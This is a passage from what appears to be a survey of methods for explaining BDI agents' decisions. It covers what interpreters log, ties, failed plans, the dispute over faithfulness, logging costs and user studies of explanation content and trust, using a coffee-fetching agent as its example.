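The agent works out `staffCardAvailable` whenever it needs it. The log contains changes to `ownCard` and `colleagueCard`, but none to `staffCardAvailable`.

Suppose the agent has lost its own card, the last colleague with a card has gone home, and the agent buys coffee at the shop. If somebody asks why it didn't go to the kitchen, Ex-Plan correctly identifies `staffCardAvailable` as the missing condition, then searches the log for an event that made it false and finds none. Davies and Esfandiari suggest that the interpreter should log changes in what the rules imply, or insert an equivalent event each time it evaluates a rule.

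AgentSpeaX handles simple rules directly. For example, if a rule defines a room as dirty whenever it contains debris, and the agent believes there is debris, the explanation can mention that the room is dirty. But Winikoff and colleagues exclude recursive rules, rules with negation and conclusions that the agent can reach in several ways. The staff card has two derivations, so even this small example seems to be excluded.

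An explainer could instead keep a copy of the rules, reconstruct the agent's beliefs at the relevant moment and evaluate the condition again. This gives the right answer as long as the rules contain nothing random and haven't changed since. The explainer must still choose what to report, because the condition can hold for more than one reason. In the original run, the agent had its own card and could also have borrowed one, and either was enough to make the kitchen plan applicable.

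### Ties

Dennis and Oren write that letting SimpleBDI break ties at random loses no generality. That seems fair as a description of how an agent runs, but an explanation has to distinguish a random choice from a preference. An explainer could tell them apart from the trace, which shows that the priorities were equal. "I chose at random" would then be a complete explanation, and any further reason would be made up.

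TriQPAN's events don't show how the agent broke a tie, but adding the tie-breaking rule to the event would solve this.

Some randomness is harder to capture, such as the queries Koeman mentions that select a random element from a list. These queries belong to the language in which the agent represents its knowledge, below the level of the agent programming language. A logger that tracks plans and goals can therefore record the result of such a query, but not that it was chosen at random.

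### Repeated goals

Suppose the coffee agent goes to the kitchen in the morning and again in the afternoon, and someone asks why it made the afternoon trip. AgentSpeaX looks for plan instances that the agent selected no later than the action and whose bodies contain that action, directly or through subgoals. The morning's plan instance also meets these conditions, so the rule, taken literally, would explain the afternoon trip partly by the agent's desire for coffee that morning.

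Winikoff and colleagues therefore assume that each step belongs to only one plan instance. Their Prolog program enforces this by attaching a time to every step in a plan body, which separates the two trips without renaming them.

The recorded times must be fine enough, however, to separate choices made between actions. In the published cleaning-robot example, the clock advances with each action, and four goals share the time stamp 2. The coffee agent likewise makes two choices, the kitchen and then its own card, before it does anything visible. If a colleague walked off with the other card between those choices, a clock that counts only actions would give both choices the same time, and the trace could not show which beliefs each one used. Counting turns of the reasoning cycle avoids this.

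### Interleaved intentions

An agent often pursues several intentions in turn. Suppose the coffee agent is also delivering a parcel to the kitchen. Koeman and colleagues include intention numbers in their log, which prevent a plan for the parcel from appearing as the reason for fetching a card.

The numbers don't show how one intention affects another. AgentSpeaX omits a precondition from an explanation if any earlier step in the trace established it. If the agent was already in the kitchen because of the parcel, the explanation for making coffee would leave out that it was there, as though going there had been part of the coffee plan. A listener might well want to know that the agent made coffee there because it happened to be passing.

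A user may also want to know why the agent worked on one intention before the other. Gwendolen keeps its intentions in a queue by default and moves the current one to the back on every cycle. Its logger records each selection of an intention, but the published rules define no explanation for this event. A user could therefore find out why the agent made coffee, but not why it did so before delivering the parcel.

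### Failed plans

In its introduction, *AgentSpeaX* promises faithful explanations even when plans fail. Its time stamps do prevent one mistake in the case of the visitor who found Ann gone and went to the shop instead. The explainer checks the office plan against the beliefs the visitor held when choosing the shop. By then the visitor knew Ann was out, so the explainer doesn't wrongly attribute the choice to a preference for the shop.

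It does not mention the failed attempt either, because none of the rules refers to failure. A broken pod machine would be harder to explain correctly. Ann is still in, so the office plan's condition still holds, and the visitor goes to the shop only because he has just tried the office and failed. An explainer that treats this choice as evidence of a preference will report a preference that doesn't exist. To avoid this error, the interpreter has to log that the plan failed, which action failed, and that it then excluded the plan from the next choice. Yan and colleagues' logger records failed actions. Rodriguez and colleagues let users ask why an agent dropped a goal, but they had only partly implemented this query when they published.

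### Internal actions with unknown effects

Plans can also call internal actions, which are ordinary code that runs inside the agent. A developer might write a single coffee plan that calls an internal action to find the best source of coffee and then goes there, so the whole decision takes place in that code.

AgentSpeaX ignores internal actions unless somebody has described their preconditions and effects or the effects show up in the trace. Winikoff and colleagues argue that the resulting explanations may be less detailed but are never unsound, meaning that every factor they include is true. For this agent, the explanation would contain the desire for coffee and little else, leaving out the calculation that sent the agent to the kitchen. That explanation is faithful if it only has to avoid falsehoods, but not if it must also include what made the difference, which somebody investigating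 an accident will surely want to know.

TriQPAN does better in this case if the developer follows its rules. The developer would have to make the calculation a separate decision and include its inputs and criterion in the event.

### The dispute over faithfulness

In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff and colleagues object to the argumentation schemes of Panisson and colleagues and the dialogue of Dennis and Oren on the grounds that both rely on "auxiliary explanatory machinery" that runs alongside the agent's execution semantics.

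Dennis and Oren could reply that their method only determines the order in which facts are revealed. Participants may assert a belief, plan or percept only if it is in their own trace, and the interpreter produces the agent's trace directly. For agents in richer languages, Dennis and Oren would also need to prove that the SimpleBDI translation always makes the same choices as the original program.

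The criticism is justified if an agent acts first and looks for a supporting argument when somebody asks, but it does not apply to agents such as the rescue robot of Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues, which uses arguments to decide which goals to pursue.

AgentSpeaX can be criticised on similar grounds. Its explainer is a separate program outside the interpreter. According to the text, the agent reports plan instances, among other things, to the explainer, but in the published diagram the message about a new goal contains only the agent's beliefs, the goal and the time, and the explainer adds the plan. This makes no difference for a Jason agent with the default settings, because the beliefs determine the plan. If the agent chose plans in any other way, the explainer could not reliably identify the selected plan unless the agent reported it.

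Winikoff and colleagues defend the separation by arguing that it does not change the agent's behaviour, and that what matters is that the explainer works from a record of the real run. This is a good defence, but Dennis and Oren can use it too.

An explanation can be wrong because the record is inaccurate or because the rules for interpreting it don't match how the agent chooses, so these are probably better things to argue about than where the explainer is located. Suppose a Jason agent takes the kitchen plan because it comes first, but a developer has drawn its goal-plan tree with an ordinary choice node at the top. The explanation will include a preference that played no part in the choice, even though every log entry is correct. An explainer inside the interpreter can also be wrong, since a TriQPAN event can contain an outdated criterion.

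The logger for Gwendolen comes closest to what Winikoff and colleagues ask for. Koeman and colleagues simplify the language's execution semantics to nine transition rules and mark most of them with the event that the interpreter logs when it applies the rule. Anyone can therefore check the log against the semantics line by line. However, the explanations they build from the log don't cover why-not questions, which pose most of the difficulty.

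The record must also stay accurate after the run. Winikoff notes that the people who control the log may have reasons to alter it, for example after a collision involving a self-driving car, and suggests encryption or a separate hardware recorder.

### What logging costs

The best measurements of how logging affects agents' speed come from Koeman. Four GOAL agents controlled characters in the shooter game Unreal Tournament 3, and the researchers counted how many reasoning cycles the agents completed per minute with different kinds of logging. The figures are totals for the four agents, averaged over ten runs.

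| What the interpreter records | Reasoning cycles | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3,256 | none |
| percepts and messages | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| also changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| also the matching lines of source code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| the complete state every time | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Recording changes together with source code reduced the agents' speed by about a tenth, while recording complete states reduced it by about nine tenths and took about 74 times as much space. Comparable debuggers for Java and Smalltalk slow programs by a factor of 2 to 300, because they record low-level operations instead of an agent's decisions.

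Koeman rejects recording only percepts and messages and re-running the agent to answer each question, even though logging them adds little overhead. Going back a single step means restarting the agent and replaying almost the whole run, which took about 2.5 seconds for one minute of play, compared with half a second using the log of changes. A more serious problem is that the replay goes wrong as soon as the agent makes a random choice.

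In AgentSpeaX's diagram, the agent sends its beliefs to the explainer with every action and every new goal. If it sends all of them each time, its logging is close to the kind with the highest overhead in the table. Sending only the changes would give the explainer the same information.

At 21 MB a minute, the four agents would produce about 30 GB a day, which is manageable for a research project but awkward for a fleet of small robots. The figures also exclude the data needed to answer the shop question, because GOAL's log covered beliefs and goals but not the available plans or the reason for choosing one. TriQPAN stores all of this for every decision, but nobody has measured the overhead. Winikoff suggests saving space by storing less and letting the explainer query the component again when someone asks a question. This is sensible if the component never changes, but if somebody has updated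 it since the run, the answer will describe the new version.

### Learned choices and generated plans

Earlier agents held the reason for a choice in symbolic form, even if nobody logged it, but many agents now do not. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) survey systems that use machine learning for beliefs, desires, intentions or actions, and find dozens of new frameworks every year. Choosing between plans is one of the older uses. Ancona and colleagues trace it from early experiments with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to recent versions with deep neural networks.

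Suppose the coffee agent has learned from experience which source of coffee to prefer, and its network scores the kitchen at 0.71 and the shop at 0.64. The interpreter can log both scores. They look like TriQPAN's ratings, but nobody can break them down into quality, cost and availability. The explanation "I prefer the kitchen to the shop" would still be true, but the agent could not give a reason for the preference.

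Learned perception causes the same problem one step earlier. Winikoff imagines a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian because its image classifier did not recognise a person carrying packages. The car's rule-based component can explain its decision from its beliefs, but the fault is in the classifier, and a BDI explanation goes back only as far as the percept. Winikoff therefore proposes giving each component its own recorder and explainer, with references between them, so that a question about the belief can be passed to the classifier's explainer. That explainer could then run the classifier on variants of the image to find out what would have changed the result. The belief could also include a confidence level, such as 75%.

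Winikoff and colleagues warn that plans written by a language model lack a stable symbolic structure, which makes behaviour harder to trace. The interpreter can partly remedy this by logging the text of each new plan, the prompt that produced it and the time when it entered the plan library. If the plan has a context condition, an explainer can use it like any other. But several methods assume that the library doesn't change. Davies and Esfandiari, for example, treat it as fixed once the agent has loaded its plans. If plans can be added later, the log would also have to show which plans existed at each choice.

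Why-not questions are the hardest to answer when a language model writes plans on request. If the model writes only a kitchen plan, the agent has no shop plan to reject. Ex-Plan would search the library for a plan that goes to the shop and find none. The agent did not go to the shop because the model never proposed a plan for it, and the trace does not record why.

If the model wrote out reasoning before the plan, it makes sense to log it. Ancona and colleagues show that such reasoning fits their definition of a trace, with each prompt the model gives itself as one step, although they describe the model's internal state as impossible to inspect. The logged text is evidence of what the model wrote, but it cannot establish whether that reasoning produced the plan.

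Agiollo and Omicini are more worried about frameworks that drop beliefs, goals and intentions altogether because a language model seems to manage without them. They call this "eliminativism", following a paper by Ricci and colleagues. An interpreter in such a framework would have no beliefs, goals or intentions to log, and all these explanation methods use them.

### A test of faithfulness

The dispute over faithfulness is partly an empirical one. If an explanation cites a belief as a reason for a choice, then changing that belief should normally change the choice. For a BDI agent this is easy to try:

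1. Use the log to restore the agent's state just before it made the choice.
2. Change one belief directly in the belief base, without creating the event that would normally follow, since this could trigger an unrelated plan.
3. Let the interpreter choose again, and compare the result with the original.

Our example is a coffee agent written in Jason. Its plans come in the order kitchen, office, shop, and it prefers its own card to a colleague's. For now, we treat `staffCardAvailable` as an ordinary belief.

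| Change | New choice |
|---|---|
| Ann is in | kitchen, as before |
| the agent has no money | kitchen, as before |
| no staff card is available | shop |
| the agent doesn't have its own card | kitchen, with a colleague's card |

The six-factor explanation from the goal-plan tree includes Ann's absence, which fails the test because the agent would have gone to the kitchen anyway. The three-factor explanation, which takes plan order into account, includes only the two beliefs about cards and the desire for kitchen coffee, and both beliefs pass. This failure shows that the tree has a node of the wrong type, which nobody could have seen from the explanation alone.

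The same idea works for the other methods:

- *Dialogue:* run the original program and its SimpleBDI translation from the same altered beliefs. If they choose differently, the translation is wrong.
- *Argumentation:* deliver the messages from Ben and Rita in the opposite order. If the agent now believes Ben, it was going by the latest message, and the argument about receptionists was a rationalisation.
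- *TriQPAN:* change the cost, which is in the formula, and the distance, which is not. Only the cost should be able to affect the choice.
- *Preferences:* swap the kitchen and shop plans in the program. If the agent then goes to the shop, plan order was the reason, whatever the explanation called it.

Changing one belief at a time can miss a real reason. If the agent works out `staffCardAvailable` from the two rules given earlier, the kitchen plan stays applicable when either the agent's own card or the colleague's is taken away. The test would indicate that neither card mattered to the choice of the kitchen, although losing both would have sent the agent to the shop. Testers therefore need to change some beliefs in combination. They should also change beliefs that the explanation doesn't cite, because otherwise they won't notice if it leaves out a reason.

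An agent that breaks ties at random may choose differently when re-run, even if nothing has changed. Testers who alter a belief to see its effect therefore have to repeat the decision with and without the change and compare how often the agent makes each choice. Re-running only that decision is safest. Koeman notes that multi-agent systems rarely behave the same way twice, so differences later in the run may have nothing to do with the altered belief.

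No published evaluation of these methods seems to include such a test. It would be most valuable for agents with learned components, because it doesn't require a symbolic reason. A tester can raise the price of shop coffee and check whether the network's preference for the kitchen grows, even if nobody can interpret its scores.

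## How much to say, who decides, and what people make of it

Even if all six factors behind the coffee agent's trip to fetch its card are faithful, few people would want to hear every one, so somebody has to choose among them. In some methods the explainer selects once, by fixed rules, and in others the listener guides the selection by asking further questions. The dispute over selection, unlike the one over faithfulness, depends on how people react, and several research groups have tried to find out how they do.

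### One answer or several questions

Goal-plan trees, Ex-Plan and AgentSpeaX answer a question in a single response. The asker can supply a foil, but the rules select everything else. This is quick, and it helps people who don't know what to ask. Everybody who asks the same question about the same run gets the same answer, which is useful if an investigator later needs to check what explanation the user received.

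The drawback is that the rules don't account for what the listener already knows. Ann's office-mate will be told that Ann is out, even though he or she probably knows it. The developer who writes the rules also decides what to leave out of every explanation, such as the order of the plans in the program.

The trace dialogue, TriQPAN's queries and the clickable explanations of Koeman and colleagues let the listener choose more of what is explained. Somebody who knows that Ann is out won't ask about her, and can stop as soon as they are satisfied. But they may stop too early. If the coffee agent first answers that it needed a card for the kitchen, a listener who accepts this won't learn that the agent had money and preferred the kitchen to the shop. Asking questions also takes effort, and a person who suspects the wrong cause can get a series of true answers that don't help.

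An explainer could combine the two by giving a short answer first and more on request. Winikoff suggests making contrastive explanations interactive in this way, through a dialogue or a graphical interface, but has not tested the idea. Most participants in the study by Xu and colleagues preferred a dialogue to a proof tree, but comparing the dialogue with a short, filtered answer would have been a harder test. The studies of BDI agents have all used single answers, and most are about what such an answer should contain.

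### Goals for experts, beliefs for beginners

Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2010), in *Do You Get It?*, tested the three fixed patterns (parent goal, enabling belief, next action) on 30 people who knew how to make pancakes. Each person rated explanations from one pattern for 11 actions of a virtual cook. The researchers expected the best pattern to depend on how an action relates to its parent goal. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, give the average usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5, leaving out one action:

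| The action is | Parent goal | Enabling belief | Next action or goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of several to do in any order | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| one of several alternatives | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| a step in a fixed sequence | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The type of action made a difference, but not in the pattern Broekens and colleagues had predicted. Mentioning what comes next was useful only for actions that could be done in any order. In this model, those actions always belonged to a phase that was followed by another, so people learned from the explanation what the cook was preparing for.

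No pattern did well. Even the best scores were close to 3, the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale, so people were roughly neutral. Harbers and colleagues argue that these scores are not low because they are above 2.5, but 2.5 is below the midpoint. With ten raters per pattern, differences of a few tenths mean little. The last part of the study, in which participants saw the cook's goal tree and chose the parts they would use to explain each action, is more informative. They chose 1.7 elements on average, often a goal together with a belief.

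*Guidelines* also reports two studies of firefighting. In one, eight navy instructors explained the actions of virtual crew members in their own words. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained one element and 26 contained two. When the instructors then chose from ready-made explanations, they mostly picked goals. In the other study, 20 people who knew nothing about firefighting also chose from ready-made explanations. They picked the enabling belief 85% of the time when the action was one of several alternatives, and 97% of the time when the firefighter did it only under certain conditions.

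Harbers and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that beginners can guess a firefighter's goals but not the beliefs behind a particular action, while experts may not realise how easy the goals are to guess. The studies used different actions, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, no fixed selection of goals and beliefs will suit everybody. Kopecka, Such and Luck have looked for other relevant differences between users, including how rational and autonomous they think a household robot is. An explainer that answers only once would need to know about these differences in advance, but in a dialogue the listener's questions partly make up for not knowing.

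*Guidelines* recommends giving, by default, the parent goal and the belief directly above the action. For the coffee agent's first action, that would be "I wanted a staff card, and I had my own." None of the ready-made explanations in these studies contained a preference, so the studies could not show whether people want one.

### Preferences with and without grounds

Winikoff and colleagues did include preferences. They recruited 109 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told each of them which coffee the visitor had fetched. The participants then ranked five explanations. For pod coffee from Ann's office, they were roughly as follows:

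- *Preference and belief:* this is the best coffee available, and I had no money.
- *Abstract preference:* this is the best coffee available.
- *Concrete preference:* this coffee is better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's.
- *Beliefs:* I had no money, and Ann was in.
- *Goal and enabling belief:* I wanted coffee, and Ann was in.

The combined explanation and the concrete preference did best. The abstract preference came last, except in the group whose visitor had gone to the shop, where the coffee really was the best. Two of the three groups preferred the combined explanation to the concrete preference, so including the beliefs helped.

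Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, followed this up with 74 respondents and a different scenario. A phone assistant called SAM unexpectedly buys its owner a bus ticket home, although the owner usually walks or cycles. The respondents ranked five explanations, made up of beliefs, desires, valuings and "links", which are the preparatory factors of the tree method (SAM bought the ticket so that the owner could take the bus). The ranking had three levels:

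1. beliefs and valuings
2. all four kinds of factor, or valuings alone
3. beliefs alone, or beliefs and desires

Including valuings in an explanation made the odds that a respondent would prefer it about 11 times as high. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, while links cut them by about two thirds. The result for links is uncertain because only one explanation contained any, and it was also the longest.

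Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that users don't simply prefer short explanations, and that explanations giving a single belief or desire, as in earlier work, are too short. This seems right for a single belief. But explanations giving only valuings ranked above those combining beliefs and desires, so the kind of factor probably matters more than the number of factors.

The wording of the valuing matters too. SAM's valuing was that the bus was the quickest way home and that SAM believed speed mattered most to the owner. This is much more informative than a bare valuing such as "I prefer the bus to walking". In the coffee survey, the preference without specific grounds usually came last. Both surveys are therefore good evidence for explanations that compare the options on quality, cost or time, as the 2021 method can, but much weaker evidence for bare preferences like "I prefer the kitchen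 to the shop".

### Full, contrastive or no explanation

The surveys so far measured what people like. Winikoff (2026) also measured trust, and included a group that received no explanation.

Winikoff recruited adults fluent in English through Prolific, a participant-recruitment website, and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Of the 161 people who responded, he excluded 12 who failed both attention checks, 18 who failed one, and 27 who gave inconsistent answers to the short and long questions about trust. That left 104 people, about 35 in each group. Dropping the 27 is understandable, but it removed a fifth of the participants who had passed the attention checks because of their answers about trust, the study's main outcome.

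Everyone read about two systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue, with three scenarios for each. Each scenario described the situation and the system's action, and the first two groups also read an explanation. Software selected the factors in each explanation from a goal-plan tree, and a person put them into English. After each scenario, participants rated their trust and said whether the system had done what it should. Those who read an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and their own understanding. After each system, participants answered a longer set of questions about trust. At the end, all three groups saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and said which they preferred.

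Contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones. Median trust on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.04). Participants who received contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in the first two pancake scenarios, and thought they understood it better in the second. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ significantly.

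The result for the drone is less secure than the one for the robot, partly because of its p-value and partly because the explanations contain a mistake. In two of the three drone scenarios, the drone has agreed to deliver supplies, but the published full explanations describe its task as guiding the first responder. The contrastive explanations leave out the task, so only the group given full explanations saw the mismatch, which may account for some of the difference in trust. The improvement in understanding is also doubtful, because it appeared in only one of six scenarios, with p = 0.04. In six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in four.

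Preferences depended on the scenario:

| Action | Contrastive explanation | Left out | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| took the ingredients from the cupboard | all the ingredients are at home | it had not collected them yet | contrastive |
| mixed the batter by hand | it has no mixer | it wants to make pancakes | contrastive |
| flipped the pancake with a spatula | it has a spatula | the first side was ready | full |
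| flew towards a charging station | it was not at the station | its battery was low | full |
| gave supplies to a responder | it was there with the supplies, not yet delivered | its task, its battery level | no clear preference |
| flew towards the depot | it had no supplies and was not at the depot | its task, its battery level | opinions split |

Winikoff suggests that people liked the contrastive explanation less when they had not been thinking of its foil. In the pancake example, the foil was throwing the pancake in the air to flip it. Both ways of flipping require the first side to be ready, so the filter dropped that reason and kept the one about the spatula. The resulting explanation would have been useless to someone who wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at all. It also did not mention throwing, so participants could not tell which question it answered.

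The explanation of the drone's trip to the charging station has the same problem. The foil was charging the battery, so the answer was that the drone was not at the station yet. Most people would probably have wondered why the drone had stopped helping the responder, which the low battery explains. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users name the foil.

### When an explanation does harm

Neither type of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation. Median trust without an explanation was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, slightly below the medians for contrastive explanations and above those for full explanations. (The paper gives the latter as 3.0 and 3.17 in one place and swaps them in another, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) With about 35 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

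In two scenarios, flipping the pancake and flying to the charging station, people with full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with none. In the same scenarios, participants preferred the full explanation when they saw both, so a designer who relied on preferences would have chosen the version that lowered confidence.

Winikoff speculates that overly long or complex explanations reduce trust and confidence. But the full explanations in these two scenarios had only four factors each, and the longer ones for delivering supplies and flying to the depot didn't significantly lower confidence, so length can't be the whole reason. Winikoff also mentions a study by Kaptein and colleagues of a health app for children with diabetes, where explanations made users less likely to follow the app's advice. Kaptein and colleagues suspected that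 the explanations contained too much that users already knew. This fits the pancake scenario well, since participants had just read that the first side was ready and that the robot had a spatula.

It may also matter that nobody had asked for these explanations. Few people would need to be told why a robot takes ingredients from a cupboard before making pancakes.

### Explaining only the surprises

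Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked when people want an explanation and what it should contain. Their 33 participants, all from universities, read about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first because the door is closed and it needs free hands to open it.

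Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and the reported analysis does not seem to account for this, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

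They then rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness:

| Content | Mean rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| the key conditions behind the action | 4.38 |
| the key conditions and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| many current beliefs | 3.88 |
| many current intentions | 3.34 |
| the high-level goal | 1.59 |
| the action itself | 1.53 |

The goal probably scored low here because the user had given the order and already knew the robot's overall goal. In the pancake study, the parent goal did best on average, but it was closer to the action. The long list of beliefs did surprisingly well, which suggests that people will tolerate some clutter if the list includes the relevant fact.

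Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms for Jason. For each action, the robot keeps a set of the actions that the user expects to follow it. If the next action is not in the set, the robot explains it before carrying it out, then adds it to the set. A robot that starts with empty sets will explain every transition once, so developers can add the obvious transitions in advance, such as opening a door and then going through it. The robot can keep separate sets for each user.

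To build an explanation, the robot collects the context conditions of its current plan and the plans above it, then adds its next steps, up to and including the step that changes one of those conditions. In the dishwasher example, the robot explains that the cup is used, the door is closed and its hands are empty, and that it plans to go to the dishwasher and open it.

The published pseudocode compares only neighbouring actions within one plan. Going to the dishwasher is the first action of its plan, so the robot would never flag it, even though it is the main example. Comparing each action with the last one the robot carried out, whichever plan it came from, would fix this. The formal definition of the conditions also omits those of the current plan, including the closed door, although the worked example includes them.

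A more basic limitation is that once the robot has explained a transition, it always treats that transition as expected. Suppose the coffee agent explains on Monday that it is going to the kitchen because Ann is out. If it makes the same trip on Tuesday while Ann is in, it will say nothing, although the user now has more reason to be surprised. The sets would need to record circumstances as well as actions. Wang and colleagues built a prototype but have not tested whether users find its timing or explanations helpful.

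### Trust in an agent that is wrong

In all six of Winikoff's scenarios, the system behaved sensibly, so more trust was a good outcome. But an explanation that made people trust everything would have scored just as well. To show that explanations help people trust a system appropriately, a study also has to include runs in which the system goes wrong.

The usual survey design, which includes only correct runs, can favour the less useful explanation. Suppose that people given explanation A wrongly reject 10% of correct runs and notice 80% of faulty ones, while people given explanation B wrongly reject 5% and notice 30%. The survey would favour B, because people given B accept 95% of the correct runs, compared with 90% for A. But A would be much better for anyone supervising the agent, because they would notice far more of the faulty runs.

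Studies that measure performance have mixed results. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) had people and software agents deliver coloured blocks together in a set order. The players had to coordinate because they could not see each other and saw only the blocks in their own room. When the agents explained their behaviour, people had a better experience, but the teams did not always perform better. In a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites, there was no significant difference in understanding between people given contrastive explanations and those given ordinary ones, but the contrastive group was significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

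Several of the main methods lack evidence of either kind. The papers on the trace dialogue, TriQPAN, Ex-Plan and AgentSpeaX contain demonstrations but no user studies, and nobody seems to have published a user study of any of them since.

### Comparing the methods directly

A useful comparison would show people the same runs of the same agent, explained in different ways. Six groups would cover the main options: no explanation, the full set of factors, a contrastive set, Ex-Plan's trail of events, a dialogue, and a transcript of somebody else's dialogue. Comparing the last two groups would show whether a dialogue helps because people choose the questions or because of the information it provides. All the explanations should use the same English phrases for beliefs and plans, because otherwise the study might only measure how well each team wrote its templates.

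Each participant would do the following:

1. Learn what the agent is supposed to do, then watch part of a run and write down what they expect next.
2. See what the agent did and, unless they are in the group without explanations, receive one. For the contrastive group and Ex-Plan, the foil is whatever the participant wrote down, which avoids the problem with the thrown pancake.
3. Decide whether the agent behaved correctly and, if not, say what went wrong.
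4. Predict what the agent will do in several new situations, without any further explanation.

About half of the runs would contain a planted fault. Some of the correct runs should look odd, so that participants can't simply report everything that surprises them. For the coffee agent, the faults could include these:

| Fault | What people see | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| the agent saw Ann leave but does not register her return | it passes her open door on the way to the kitchen | the belief that Ann is out, and when it last changed |
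| the kitchen plan comes before the shop plan, although the user cares most about quality | it gets bad coffee with money in its account | a preference for the kitchen, or the order of the plans |
| the shop plan lacks the condition that the agent has money | it goes to the shop and can't pay | the absence of money from its reasons |

The methods should do well on different faults. Ex-Plan would find when Ann left, but it gives no answer when both plans were available. The third fault is the hardest to spot in any explanation, because people have to notice that a reason is missing. They might do better in a dialogue, where they can ask about money directly.

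Programmers should take part as a separate group and look for the fault in the code, much like the participants in Ko and Myers's debugging test of the Whyline.

The study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If each participant looks for one fault, and half of them find it without an explanation, the researchers would need about 93 people in each group, or roughly 560 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70%. They would need fewer people if they gave each person several runs, as long as the analysis allowed for the similarity between answers from the same person.
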